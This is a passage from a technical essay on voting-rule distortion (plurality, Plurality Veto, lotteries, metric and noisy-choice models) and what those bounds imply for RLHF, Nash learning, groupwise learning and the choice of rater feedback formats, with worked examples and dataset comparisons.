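where ε is a small positive number that the organiser chooses, and then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. With ten candidates and ε = 1, the threshold is about 1.4%. Whoever wins has at least that share of first choices, so the argument for plurality's m² bound still works, with a larger constant.

Removing candidates might eliminate c*. If it does, let D be the distance from c* to the nearest remaining candidate. Nearly all voters still have their favourite candidate, and each of these voters is at least D/2 from c*. The social cost of c* is therefore nearly D/2 or more, and the nearest remaining candidate has a social cost at most D higher. So the best remaining candidate has at most slightly more than three times the social cost of c*. Plurality Veto contributes another factor of 3, so the distortion is at most 9 + ε.

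The paper proves that any deterministic rule with a utilitarian distortion on the order of m² has a metric distortion above 3 for some profiles, so some sacrifice is necessary. Nobody has shown that the metric distortion must be as high as 9.

The harmonic lottery has the opposite weakness. It can elect any candidate, even one whom every voter ranks last and who may be arbitrarily far from all of them. Truncated Harmonic starts from the Plurality Veto winner, x, and draws a random voter. Each candidate she ranks above x wins with probability ε/(6·H·r), where r is the candidate's position on her ballot and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. x wins with the remaining probability. With four candidates and ε = 1, the voter's first choice has an 8% chance of beating x, and x wins at least five times out of six. These small chances are enough to bring the utilitarian distortion close to the order of √m, while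 the metric distortion is at most 4.

With top-k ballots, no single rule can match the best rule for each model unless the lists are long. A deterministic rule must elect somebody's first choice to keep utilitarian distortion finite, so the earlier bound proportional to m − k + 1 applies to it. Suppose m − k + 1 candidates share the first choices equally, and the remaining k − 1 candidates fill the other places on every ballot. The winner then has a first-choice share of 1/(m − k + 1) and appears on no other ballots, so the near-copies metric gives a metric distortion of at least 2(m − k + 1) − 1. With 20 candidates and ten names per ballot, this lower bound is 21, whereas a rule chosen only for metric distortion can guarantee 13.

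A lottery has low utilitarian distortion only if candidates nobody lists have some chance of winning, but any such chance makes its metric distortion unbounded. As a result, every lottery with constant metric distortion has utilitarian distortion of at least the order of (m/k)^1.5, instead of m/k. Such a lottery can achieve utilitarian distortion of order √m only if voters list at least about m^(2/3) names. With 1,000 candidates, that is roughly 100 names instead of 32, ignoring constant factors. For shorter lists, an organiser can mix a rule that suits one model with a rule that suits the other, but the best possible combinations are still unknown.

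### Voters close to their first choice

An organiser may instead have reason to assume that, in addition to distances forming a metric, voters are α-decisive. This means that each voter's distance to her favourite is at most α times her distance to any other candidate. When α is 1, this adds no restriction. Smaller values lowered the bound for Random Dictatorship, and they help other rules too.

We can put this into the pairing argument for Plurality Veto, which bounds voter v's distance to the winner by her own distance to c* plus her partner φ(v)'s distances to c* and to φ(v)'s favourite. If that favourite isn't c* itself, φ(v) is at most α times as far from it as from c*. The total is then at most

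d(v, c*) + (1 + α)·d(φ(v), c*),

and averaging over the voters gives a distortion of at most 2 + α.

For plurality, the same change turns 2/f − 1 into (1 + α)/f − 1, where f is the winner's first-choice share. For the lower bound on lotteries, Anshelevich and Postl adapt the tied two-candidate election. One candidate's supporters are at the same point as their candidate. The other's supporters are at distance α/(1 + α) from their own candidate and 1/(1 + α) from the first. The voters' total distance to the second candidate is then 1 + 2α times their total distance to the first, so choosing by a fair coin has a distortion of 1 + α.

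| Rule | α = 1 | α = 1/2 | α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ten candidates | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Random Dictatorship, many voters | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Lower bound for every lottery | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Anshelevich and Postl achieve a distortion of 1 + α with two candidates by adjusting the lottery proportional to squares. They achieve the same distortion with any number of candidates if everyone is on a line. When α is 0, the distortion on a line is 1, so a committee whose members differ along a single dimension can find its best chair from rankings alone.

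Decisiveness doesn't solve plurality's problem with near-copies, and it is also a poor assumption for fields that contain them. A rater who finds two wordings of a reply almost equally good is decisive only if both are nearly perfect for her.

The organiser could also ask voters how strongly they feel. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) studies rules that use information about which voters' preferences exceed some threshold of strength. Suppose there are two candidates, and each voter says only whether one is at least twice as far from her as the other, and if so, which. The organiser elects the candidate with more strong supporters. In the worst case, the candidates have equally many. The loser's strong supporters are at distance 0 from the loser and Δ from the winner, while the winner's are at distance Δ/3 from the winner and 2Δ/3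 from the loser. The ratio of the winner's total distance to the loser's is then (1 + 1/3)/(2/3) = 2. Voters without a strong preference can't raise this ratio above 2, since neither candidate is more than twice as far from them as the other. The organiser can therefore guarantee a distortion of 2 without learning which candidate those voters prefer, compared with 3 when every voter names a favourite but gives no indication of strength.

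## What distortion says about training on pairwise comparisons

Raters don't choose between chatbot replies with perfect consistency, so their choices reveal something about how strong their preferences are. A rater who finds two replies almost equally good may pick either one, while a rater who strongly prefers one will nearly always pick it. Over many raters, a reply's share of the choices therefore depends on the strength of their preferences as well as the direction. This information about strength can keep distortion bounded for any number of replies, without any assumption about distances. How low the distortion gets depends on how the developer turns the comparisons into a policy, and the usual method does not have the best guarantee.

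### One reward for everybody

Developers usually train language models on pairwise comparisons using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first fit a reward model, which assigns a score r(x) to each response x, to raters' comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

To fit the scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers x to y with probability

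σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The developer chooses the scores that make the observed choices most likely. Since all raters share one set of scores, the model treats a disagreement between a devout rater and a secular one the same as one rater giving inconsistent answers.

With enough comparisons and a separate score for every response, this procedure amounts to a voting rule from the 18th century. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random response from the pool that the developer uses for comparisons. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the fitted rewards put responses in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, a small change to r(x) cannot make the data more likely, which requires the model to predict the right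 overall win rate for x:

Borda(x) = average of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over responses y from the pool.

The right-hand side depends on x only through r(x) and increases with r(x), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. The equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

The order can therefore depend on what else is in the pool. Suppose 65% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer c to a. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, and a response has a 50% chance against itself, the Borda scores are 51.7% for a, 50% for c and 48.3% for b. Now add an exact copy of c:

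| Response | Borda score with one c | Borda score with two copies of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 51.7% | 48.8% |
| b | 48.3% | 51.3% |
| c | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The copy reverses the whole order, although no rater has changed her mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight in the fit to responses that have many others close to them. The developer then has to decide which responses count as close.

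Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which adds further errors. For instance, a reward that has to be a weighted sum of fixed features can rank y above x even when every rater prefers x. The results below exclude such errors and show how much is lost even with a perfect fit.

### What noisy choices reveal

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each rater her own utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for every response x. She prefers x to y with probability

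σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))),

where β, the same for everyone, measures how sharply choices follow utilities. Each rater compares one random pair. As in the utilitarian model, distortion compares average utility, or welfare, with the best possible, here given unlimited comparisons. The utilities don't have to add up to 1, so the model allows some raters to care much more than others.

If every rater had the same utilities, the win rates would reveal every utility gap exactly, and the developer could find the best response. The difficulty is that each win rate averages over different raters, and the average of a curved function doesn't determine the average gap. The curve looks like this for β = 5:

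| Utility gap | Chance of picking the preferred response | Percentage points above 50%, per 0.1 of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 4.9 |

The last column falls, so the tally gives strong preferences too little weight. A gap ten times as large moves the win rate only about four times as far. If the column were constant, a response's average margin over another would be proportional to the difference in their welfare. The tally is still much better than one based on consistent choices, which give every gap the same weight.

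Noise also helps when utilities do come from distances. In the worst case for the tied two-candidate election, everyone who voted for a was indifferent. If those voters choose at random, a gets only about a quarter of the votes, and a majority vote correctly elects b. According to Gölz and colleagues, Goyal and Sarmasarkar showed in *Metric Distortion under Probabilistic Voting* (2025) that random choices following the Bradley–Terry model can reduce the metric distortion of particular voting rules. The reduction is larger when utilities don't come from distances, where distortion without noise grows with the number of candidates.

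Noise in raters' choices makes some rules perform worse. Suppose every rater values the same response at 1 and all others at 0, and names a favourite with probability proportional to e^(β·u), where u is the response's value to her. With 1,000 responses and β = 5, she names the best one only 13% of the time. Random Dictatorship would then have a distortion of about 7.7, even though all raters agree on the values. The same response would win 99.3% of its pairwise comparisons.

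The model makes the strong assumption that β is the same for every rater, so it treats more consistent choices as a sign of stronger preferences. If two raters feel equally strongly but one reads the replies less attentively, the less attentive rater's preferences count for less. The common β plays the same role as the common unit of length in the metric model, and it is just as hard to verify.

### The tangent and the chord

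We can bound the curve by two straight lines. Its slope is steepest at 0, where σ rises at a rate of L = 1/4. For a utility gap t between 0 and 1, the tangent at 0 therefore gives

σ(βt) − 1/2 ≤ L·βt.

The curve bends downwards on this range, so it also stays above the chord that joins its endpoints:

σ(βt) − 1/2 ≥ ℓ·βt, where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Now take a rater with utilities u(x) and u(y). If she prefers x, the tangent limits how often she picks it, and if she prefers y, the chord sets a minimum on how often x loses. Since ℓ is at most L and utilities are never negative, one inequality covers both cases:

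σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β·(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so we can average it over the raters. Write W for welfare and p for the share of choices that x wins against y. Then

p − 1/2 ≤ β·(L·W(x) − ℓ·W(y)).

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left side is not negative, and W(y) can be at most L/ℓ times W(x). Filling in the two slopes gives

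L/ℓ = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The factor is 1.08 for β = 1, because the curve is nearly straight over the whole range, and 2.53 for β = 5. For larger β it is close to β/2 and grows without limit, because very sharp choices give almost no information about how strong the preferences are.

A head-to-head winner thus has at least a known fraction of the loser's welfare, much as the metric model limited a majority winner's total distance from the voters. No response is expected to beat a maximal lottery head to head, so the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best response, and its distortion is at most L/ℓ for any number of responses.

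### Populations that look like coin flips

No method can guarantee lower distortion from one comparison per rater when there are many responses. Suppose β = 5 and 19.9% of the raters value one response, a, at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80.1% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Against any other response, a's chance of winning is 49.3 percentage points above 50% with a rater in the first group and 12.2 points below 50% with a rater in the second. Weighted by group size, these differences cancel, so a wins half the time overall. Each rater values the other responses equally, so every comparison between them is also a fair coin flip. Yet the welfare of a is 0.199, about 2.5 times the 0.080 of any other response.

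Any other response in place of a could have produced the same data. With m responses, at least one gets a probability of 1/m or less, and the adversary makes that one the best. As the majority's utility approaches 0, and the minority shrinks to keep the balance, the welfare ratio approaches L/ℓ. The bound then depends on m only through the chance of guessing the best response. For β = 5, the bound is 1.83 with four responses, 2.50 with 100, and 2.53 as m grows without limit.

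If each rater makes several comparisons, a developer could notice that raters who pick response a once tend to pick it again. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with this information, the bound applies to every method that gives a response at most a 1/m chance if it loses to every other response head to head. RLHF and maximal lotteries are both such methods when there is no limit on drift. A method could therefore beat the bound only if it sometimes gave more than a 1/m chance to a response that loses to all the others.

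### RLHF against Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. The players in the game that defines the lottery now choose policies, and the method doesn't need to summarise each response with a single score. In practice, developers approximate the solution by self-play, training the policy against versions of itself.

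Without a limit on drift, Nash learning has exactly the distortion L/ℓ in the worst case. RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda score, for which Gölz and colleagues prove a weaker bound. A Borda winner, w, does well against an average response from the pool but needn't beat the best response, x\*. Let W̄ be the average welfare of the pool. Since w wins at least half of its comparisons with the pool, W̄ is at most L/ℓ times W(w). Since its Borda score is also at least that of x\*, the tangent and chord give

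L·W(w) + (L − ℓ)·W̄ ≥ ℓ·W(x\*).

Substituting the first bound into the second shows that W(x\*) is at most (L/ℓ)² times W(w). Applying the two lines twice squares the factor:

| Sharpness β | Chance of picking the worst response over the best, for a gap of 1 | Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1.0% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
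| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 a plausible value for β, because at that value people still make a mistake 1% of the time when the gap is as large as possible. They call the resulting factor of 2.34 "quite reasonable" for a worst case. When β is large, RLHF's distortion is somewhere between roughly β and β²/4, so it is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

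An example with β = 10 shows how RLHF can go wrong:

| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.0125 | 0 |
| **Welfare** | **0.085** | **0.011** | **0.050** |

Response a beats b in 52.2% of comparisons and c in 50.2%, so Nash learning picks a, which is also the best response. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, in 50.3% of comparisons. If 98% of the pool is copies of c, this small advantage gives b the highest Borda score, and RLHF picks b, although a has 7.6 times its welfare. Nearly all raters are almost indifferent, and RLHF follows their slight preferences because it mostly compares a and b with c.

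Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also replace the raters' split on each pair with its majority winner before fitting the rewards, which changes the resulting order from Borda's to Copeland's. This discards the size of each majority, but the distortion is still at most (L/ℓ)², because a Copeland winner beats x\* directly or beats something that beats x\*, and each win contributes a factor of at most L/ℓ.

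The results also apply to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous models, asks which is better and fits one Bradley–Terry score per model. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be roughly β times less useful on average than another model. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the scores depend on which pairs users see.

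### Staying close to the starting model

Developers rarely let training move a model as far as the rewards would take it. They limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the new policy π,

KL = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/π₀(x)), summed over all responses x,

or subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The two versions are equivalent for a suitable choice of limit and multiple. Moving all the probability to a response that the starting model gives half the time costs log 2, or 0.69. If the starting model gives it once in a million times, the cost is 13.8. Distortion now compares the trained policy with the best policy inside the same limit.

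The guarantee for Nash learning still holds. Both players must choose policies inside the limit, and the best such policy, π\*, is one of the opponent's options. The Nash policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with π\*, and the tangent and chord give the factor L/ℓ as before. The argument works for any starting model, any limit and any way of choosing the pairs, as long as every pair comes up sometimes.

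For RLHF, by contrast, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which the pool consists almost entirely of a response that the starting model hardly ever gives. Here is a version with β = 10:

| Share of raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly everyone loves c, so a and b almost always lose to it. But b wins 0.0245% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 0.0223%, because the few supporters of b pick it almost every time. If nearly all comparisons involve c, b therefore gets a higher fitted reward than a. Suppose the starting model gives a and b about half the time each and c almost never. A KL limit of about 0.69 lets the developer choose freely between a and b but not reach c, so RLHF chooses b. Its welfare is 0.0002, compared with 0.1 for a, a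 ratio of 500. For the same β, the corresponding ratio for Nash learning is never more than 5.

The case is more contrived than it looks, however, because the loss comes near a factor of 500 only if the starting model gives c with a probability far below 10^(−100). The reward of c is about 8.3 higher than b's, while b's is only 0.09 higher than a's, so even a small probability of c raises the expected reward more than a switch from a to b. If c started out more likely than that, RLHF would use part of its KL budget to raise the probability of c, which nearly all raters want.

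Gölz and colleagues' second negative result holds for every β. The distortion of RLHF can be unbounded if the developer draws the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, rather than independently from one pool.

### When RLHF does well

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared responses come from the starting model itself. A follow-up paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), gives an answer more favourable to RLHF. It attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the pool of compared responses and the starting model, not to disagreement among raters.

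They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the pool and its probability under the starting model. For a range of KL penalties they call representative, distortion is on the order of β·B, up to logarithmic factors. A response 100 times as common in the pool as under the starting model has a log ratio of only 4.6, and one a million times as common has 13.8. In the example with c, the log ratio has to exceed 230. This supports their conclusion that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

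If the pool and the starting model match, distortion is of order β. That is the same order as the best possible factor, but the constant may be larger. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set out the conditions for this result:

- Each rater chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with a common β of at least 1.
- The developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the starting model.
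- There are unlimited comparisons for fitting the rewards.
- The developer clips the rewards, which means cutting off extreme values before training the policy.

The condition on the pairs is the easier one for a developer to control. Asking raters to compare fresh responses from the starting model satisfies it, but reusing old comparisons of another model's responses generally doesn't. Clipping changes the method, so the result doesn't show that RLHF is equally safe without it. The case against RLHF is much weaker than the exponential bound suggested, though Nash learning still has the stronger theoretical guarantee because it needs neither condition.

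### One policy for overlapping groups

These guarantees all concern average utility across the population, which can be high while some group does badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies who bears the loss. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. A developer who has estimated each person's weights can then solve a linear optimisation problem to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group.

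Brodkey and colleagues don't need such estimates. They let the chatbot give different users different replies, based on what it knows about them from settings or earlier conversations. If half of the users value only a religious reply to the message about loss and the other half only a secular one, every fixed lottery has a welfare of 1/2, but a chatbot that knows each user's group can achieve a welfare of 1.

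If the groups don't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning in each. Overlapping groups are harder, because a user who is both young and devout belongs to two groups but gets only one reply. Treating every combination as its own group would turn six groups into as many as 64, some with few raters.

Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. Training repeats these steps:

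1. A new rater arrives, and the method mixes the lotteries of all her groups according to their weights.
2. She compares two responses. In the active version of the method, one comes from this mixture and the other is a random alternative.
3. The method updates the lottery and the weight of every group she belongs to, shifting probability towards responses that win.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. With enough comparisons, no fixed lottery within the KL limit can beat it by more than a small margin in any group. The tangent and chord then apply within each group, so every group's welfare is at least ℓ/L times what its own best fixed lottery would achieve. No method can guarantee a better factor in general, because group membership may be unrelated to preferences.

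The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the constants are large. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives no guarantee for a group with half of the users when there are 3,000 comparisons. It requires nearly 400,000 comparisons in total to guarantee that no fixed lottery wins by more than 55% to 45% for that group.

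Groups whose members largely agree get a better guarantee. Let R be the average utility members would get from their own favourites minus the welfare of the group's best fixed lottery. The policy's welfare in the group is at most (L/ℓ − 1)·R below that of the best lottery, apart from error due to limited data. Suppose β = 5, the members' favourites would give them 0.80 on average, and the best lottery gives them 0.75. The loss is then at most 0.077, which limits the group's distortion to 1.11 instead of 2.53. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, R is 0 and the distortion approaches 1.

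### The coffee experiment

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside about 10% of the respondents to choose the groups, leaving 3,369. The six overlapping groups were all respondents and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

The researchers rescaled the ratings and used them as utilities. For each respondent in the training data, they simulated one comparison, in which the coffee with the higher rating always won and ties were broken at random. The learning methods received only these choices and the group memberships. The researchers measured welfare using the remaining respondents' ratings. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the respondents and testing on the rest in each run, and ran every split with 50 random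 seeds.

The first study recorded the distortion of the group that fared worst in each run, then averaged it over the runs. In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue while playing sixteen personas.

| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with all groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
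| GLHF with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chances, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, GLHF improves on Nash learning by 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25). Most of the improvement comes from using several groups, since GLHF with a single group does little better than Nash learning. Serving coffees at random also beat both methods that use one lottery for everyone. Those methods raised average welfare but made several groups worse off than a random coffee would have. Random choice did badly in the other study partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

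All the coffee figures are close to 1, although perfectly consistent choices correspond to an infinite β, for which the theory gives no guarantee. One reason is that every lottery must stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from equal chances. No lottery can therefore serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time, which limits how good the benchmark can be. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement, after some earlier exposure to the data, and describe both studies as exploratory.

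The test was also repeated with noisy choices. For β = 4, where the worst-case factor is 2.07, GLHF had a worst-group distortion of 1.09 in the coffee study, and Nash learning had 1.27. GLHF normally chooses its own pairs as it learns, which could have given it an advantage. When it learned from random pairs instead, its distortion rose only to 1.11.

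## Choosing a feedback format for raters who disagree

We can apply the election results to chatbot training by treating each prompt as an election. The responses are the candidates, the raters are the voters, the feedback format is the ballot, and the trained policy is a lottery over responses. The bounds then show how much a developer gains by asking raters for more information.

Raters differ from voters in one important way. Voters can usually consider every candidate, but raters see only a slate, a handful of the countless responses a model could give. Distortion compares the winner only with the best response on that slate. If all four replies to the grieving user are secular, even a perfect choice among them leaves devout users with a poor answer, and no ballot will reveal the problem. Slates with such gaps seem to be common. When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses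 to everyday prompts, on average across the models they tested, only 15% of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values.

A trained model must also generalise. Halpern and colleagues list three ways: to responses nobody rated, to prompts nobody saw and to users nobody asked. The analysis by Gölz and colleagues and the voting results both cover one prompt at a time, so they leave out the problem of unseen prompts. The bounds therefore cover only the loss from combining raters' answers, and errors in generalisation can add to it.

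### What raters report in practice

Meta built its Community Alignment dataset to capture disagreement. Each rater picks a favourite from four responses. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the responses come from a model asked for answers that represent diverse values, and the fourth is a default answer from Meta's Llama model. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same four responses. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

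*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts. Each participant saw up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. They chose scores partly because they can express how strongly someone feels, and because a developer can turn scores into a ranking but not the reverse. They also acknowledge that scoring is harder for raters and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

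OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank all four responses to prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), three of the responses covered different realistic opinions and the fourth came from GPT-4o. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the same study that also includes criteria for a good answer, such as "Give a factual reply only". Participants rated these criteria from −10 to 10.

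| Dataset | Slate | What each rater reports | Raters per slate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Four responses | A favourite | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| PRISM | Up to four responses | A score for each | One |
| CoVal | Four responses | A complete ranking, plus ratings of criteria | About 17 on average |

Only one person votes on each slate in PRISM, so it has no election in the strict sense. Disagreement shows up only when different people happen to write similar prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and preferences differed even between people who asked the same question.

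Even ten raters give only a rough picture of the wider population. If a quarter of all users would pick a certain response, at least four of the ten raters will pick it 22% of the time. A bound that a developer calculates from ten ballots therefore holds only for those ten raters.

A format can also let people reject the whole slate. *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) is a Microsoft dataset of 44,226 decisions by 8,167 players of interactive stories. Players could choose one of a few continuations or suggest their own. Their suggestions can show that a slate lacks what they want, which a pick or a ranking cannot.

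### One slate of four responses

For four responses, the worst-case distortion of the best rule for each format is:

| What each rater reports | What the developer does | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Always gives one response | 7 |
| First and second choice | Always gives one response | 3.83 |
| Complete ranking | Always gives one response | 3 |
| First choice | Samples from the best lottery | 2.5 |

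The figures for first and second choices come from Sun and Zhu. A developer who wants a single default should ask raters for their second choice as well as their first, because adding the second choice removes most of the avoidable loss.

All four figures depend on the assumption that raters' costs are distances in one shared space. They also depend on every rater seeing the same four responses and answering honestly, and on the raters' preferences matching the users'. The last figure is an average over the lottery's draws, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. A single draw can produce a response with seven times the lowest cost.

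The case for a lottery still holds without the first of these assumptions, because Random Dictatorship still has a distortion of 3 when raters' utilities only have to add up to 1. There is little reason to collect longer ballots if the developer must name one response, because even complete rankings then barely help.

### Turning picks into pairs

Most training methods take pairs as input, so developers convert other formats into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study of sycophancy, treats each pick in Community Alignment as three wins for the chosen response, which turns 3,144 picks into 9,432 pairs. This conversion also determines the voting rule.

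Suppose everyone sees the same slate, a share s_x of raters pick x and a share s_y pick y. The converted data contain a pair of x and y only when a rater picked one of them, so x wins a share

s_x / (s_x + s_y)

of these pairs. A Bradley–Terry model with rewards log s_x and log s_y predicts exactly this share. With plenty of data and a separate reward for each response, the fitted reward is therefore the logarithm of the response's first-choice share, up to a constant. The highest reward goes to the plurality winner. Real pairwise comparisons would instead have ranked the responses by Borda score.

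The penalty for drifting from the starting model then turns these rewards into a lottery. Let λ be the multiple of the KL divergence that the developer subtracts from the reward. By a standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the trained policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/λ). If the starting model gives all four responses equally often, each response's final probability is proportional to its first-choice share raised to the power 1/λ. We can put this into the exact formula for first-choice lotteries:

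| Penalty λ | Power of the first-choice share | Worst-case distortion, four responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (Random Dictatorship) | 3.00 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 1/2 | 2 (proportional to squares) | 2.73 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3.60 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 4.88 |
| Close to 0 | Very large (plurality) | 7.00 |

A moderate penalty comes very close to the best possible 2.5, while a weak one loses most of the advantage, so the penalty can matter as much as the ballot. These values of λ are not recommended settings, because real starting models rarely give four responses equally often and real reward models share parameters between responses.

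### Near-identical responses

Suppose 60% of raters want the secular message and 40% the religious one. The developer offers the religious reply once, and the secular message either once or in three wordings that its supporters like equally:

| | One secular wording | Three secular wordings |
|---|---|---|
| First choices for each secular wording | 60% | 20% |
| First choices for the religious reply | 40% | 40% |
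| Plurality winner | Secular | Religious |
| Reward of a secular wording minus reward of the religious reply | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Chance of the secular message, best first-choice lottery | 69% | 53% |
| Chance of the secular message, Random Dictatorship | 60% | 60% |

The rewards in the table come from converted picks. Their order reverses even though 60% of raters still prefer every secular wording to the religious reply.

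Asking for a second choice fixes this. Suppose supporters of the secular message list two of its wordings at random, and the other raters put a random secular wording second. Each secular wording is then on 53% of the ballots, and the religious reply is on 40%. By Sun and Zhu's formula, each secular wording has a distortion of 3 and the religious reply has 4. With first choices alone, the religious reply had the lowest distortion, at 4, and each secular wording had 9.

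Complete rankings allow the use of voting rules that exact copies don't affect. One is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. It would gather the secular votes on one wording, which would win by 60% to 40%. But real responses are seldom exact copies. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) calls two candidates perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. It shows that with four or more candidates, instant-runoff voting and two other rules that handle perfect clones can fail when even a tiny share of voters ranks another candidate between the two. But in its data from Scottish local elections, small-group deliberations and figure-skating scores, removing one of two similar candidates changed the winner less often the closer the pair was to being perfect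 clones.

Rankings also help a developer find copies. With four responses, a pair appears next to each other in half of the rankings on average, because there are so few places. A pair is therefore worth checking if nearly every rater ranks the two next to each other.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a remedy for pairwise data. They represent each response as a point in space and give it a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In their example, responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response gives the two copies a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others with 0.34 and 0.24. Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the response it resembles, so the fitted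 rewards hardly change.

An experiment tested this on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted method, the average rewards stayed about the same. The experiment is meant as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often copies cause trouble in real datasets.

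The remedy doesn't help with converted picks. It assumes that the data show how often raters prefer one response to another, but in the example with three wordings, each wording wins only 33% of its converted pairs with the religious reply. Rewards equal to the logarithms of the first-choice shares fit every pair exactly, so giving some pairs more weight doesn't change the rewards. Developers who expect near-copies should collect real comparisons or rankings, or remove the copies before anyone votes.

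They can also prevent copies when they generate the slate. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single answer, which raised the share of slates with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. In their training experiments, an AI judge labelled the data according to a chosen value, then compared the trained models with the originals. Models trained on ordinary samples beat the originals about half the time, while fine-tuned models trained on varied slates beat them roughly 70–90% of the time. Varied slates also worked much better than samples from 21 different models.

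A possible drawback is that deliberately varied responses don't come from the starting model, as the more favourable guarantee for RLHF requires. This need not matter much. If we treat all traditional replies as one candidate that makes up 4% of the starting model's output and 25% of the compared responses, the log ratio of these two shares is only 1.8.

### Sampling instead of always giving one response

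For four responses, sampling has the lowest worst-case bound, at 2.5, but this doesn't mean that it improves the average outcome for a developer's actual users.

Take the 60–40 split with one reply of each kind, at distance 1 from each other. Users who care about the difference are at the same point as their favourite, and users who don't are halfway between the two. Sampling here means giving the secular reply 60% of the time:

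| Who cares | Policy | Cost to secular users | Cost to religious users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Always secular | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | Sampling | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
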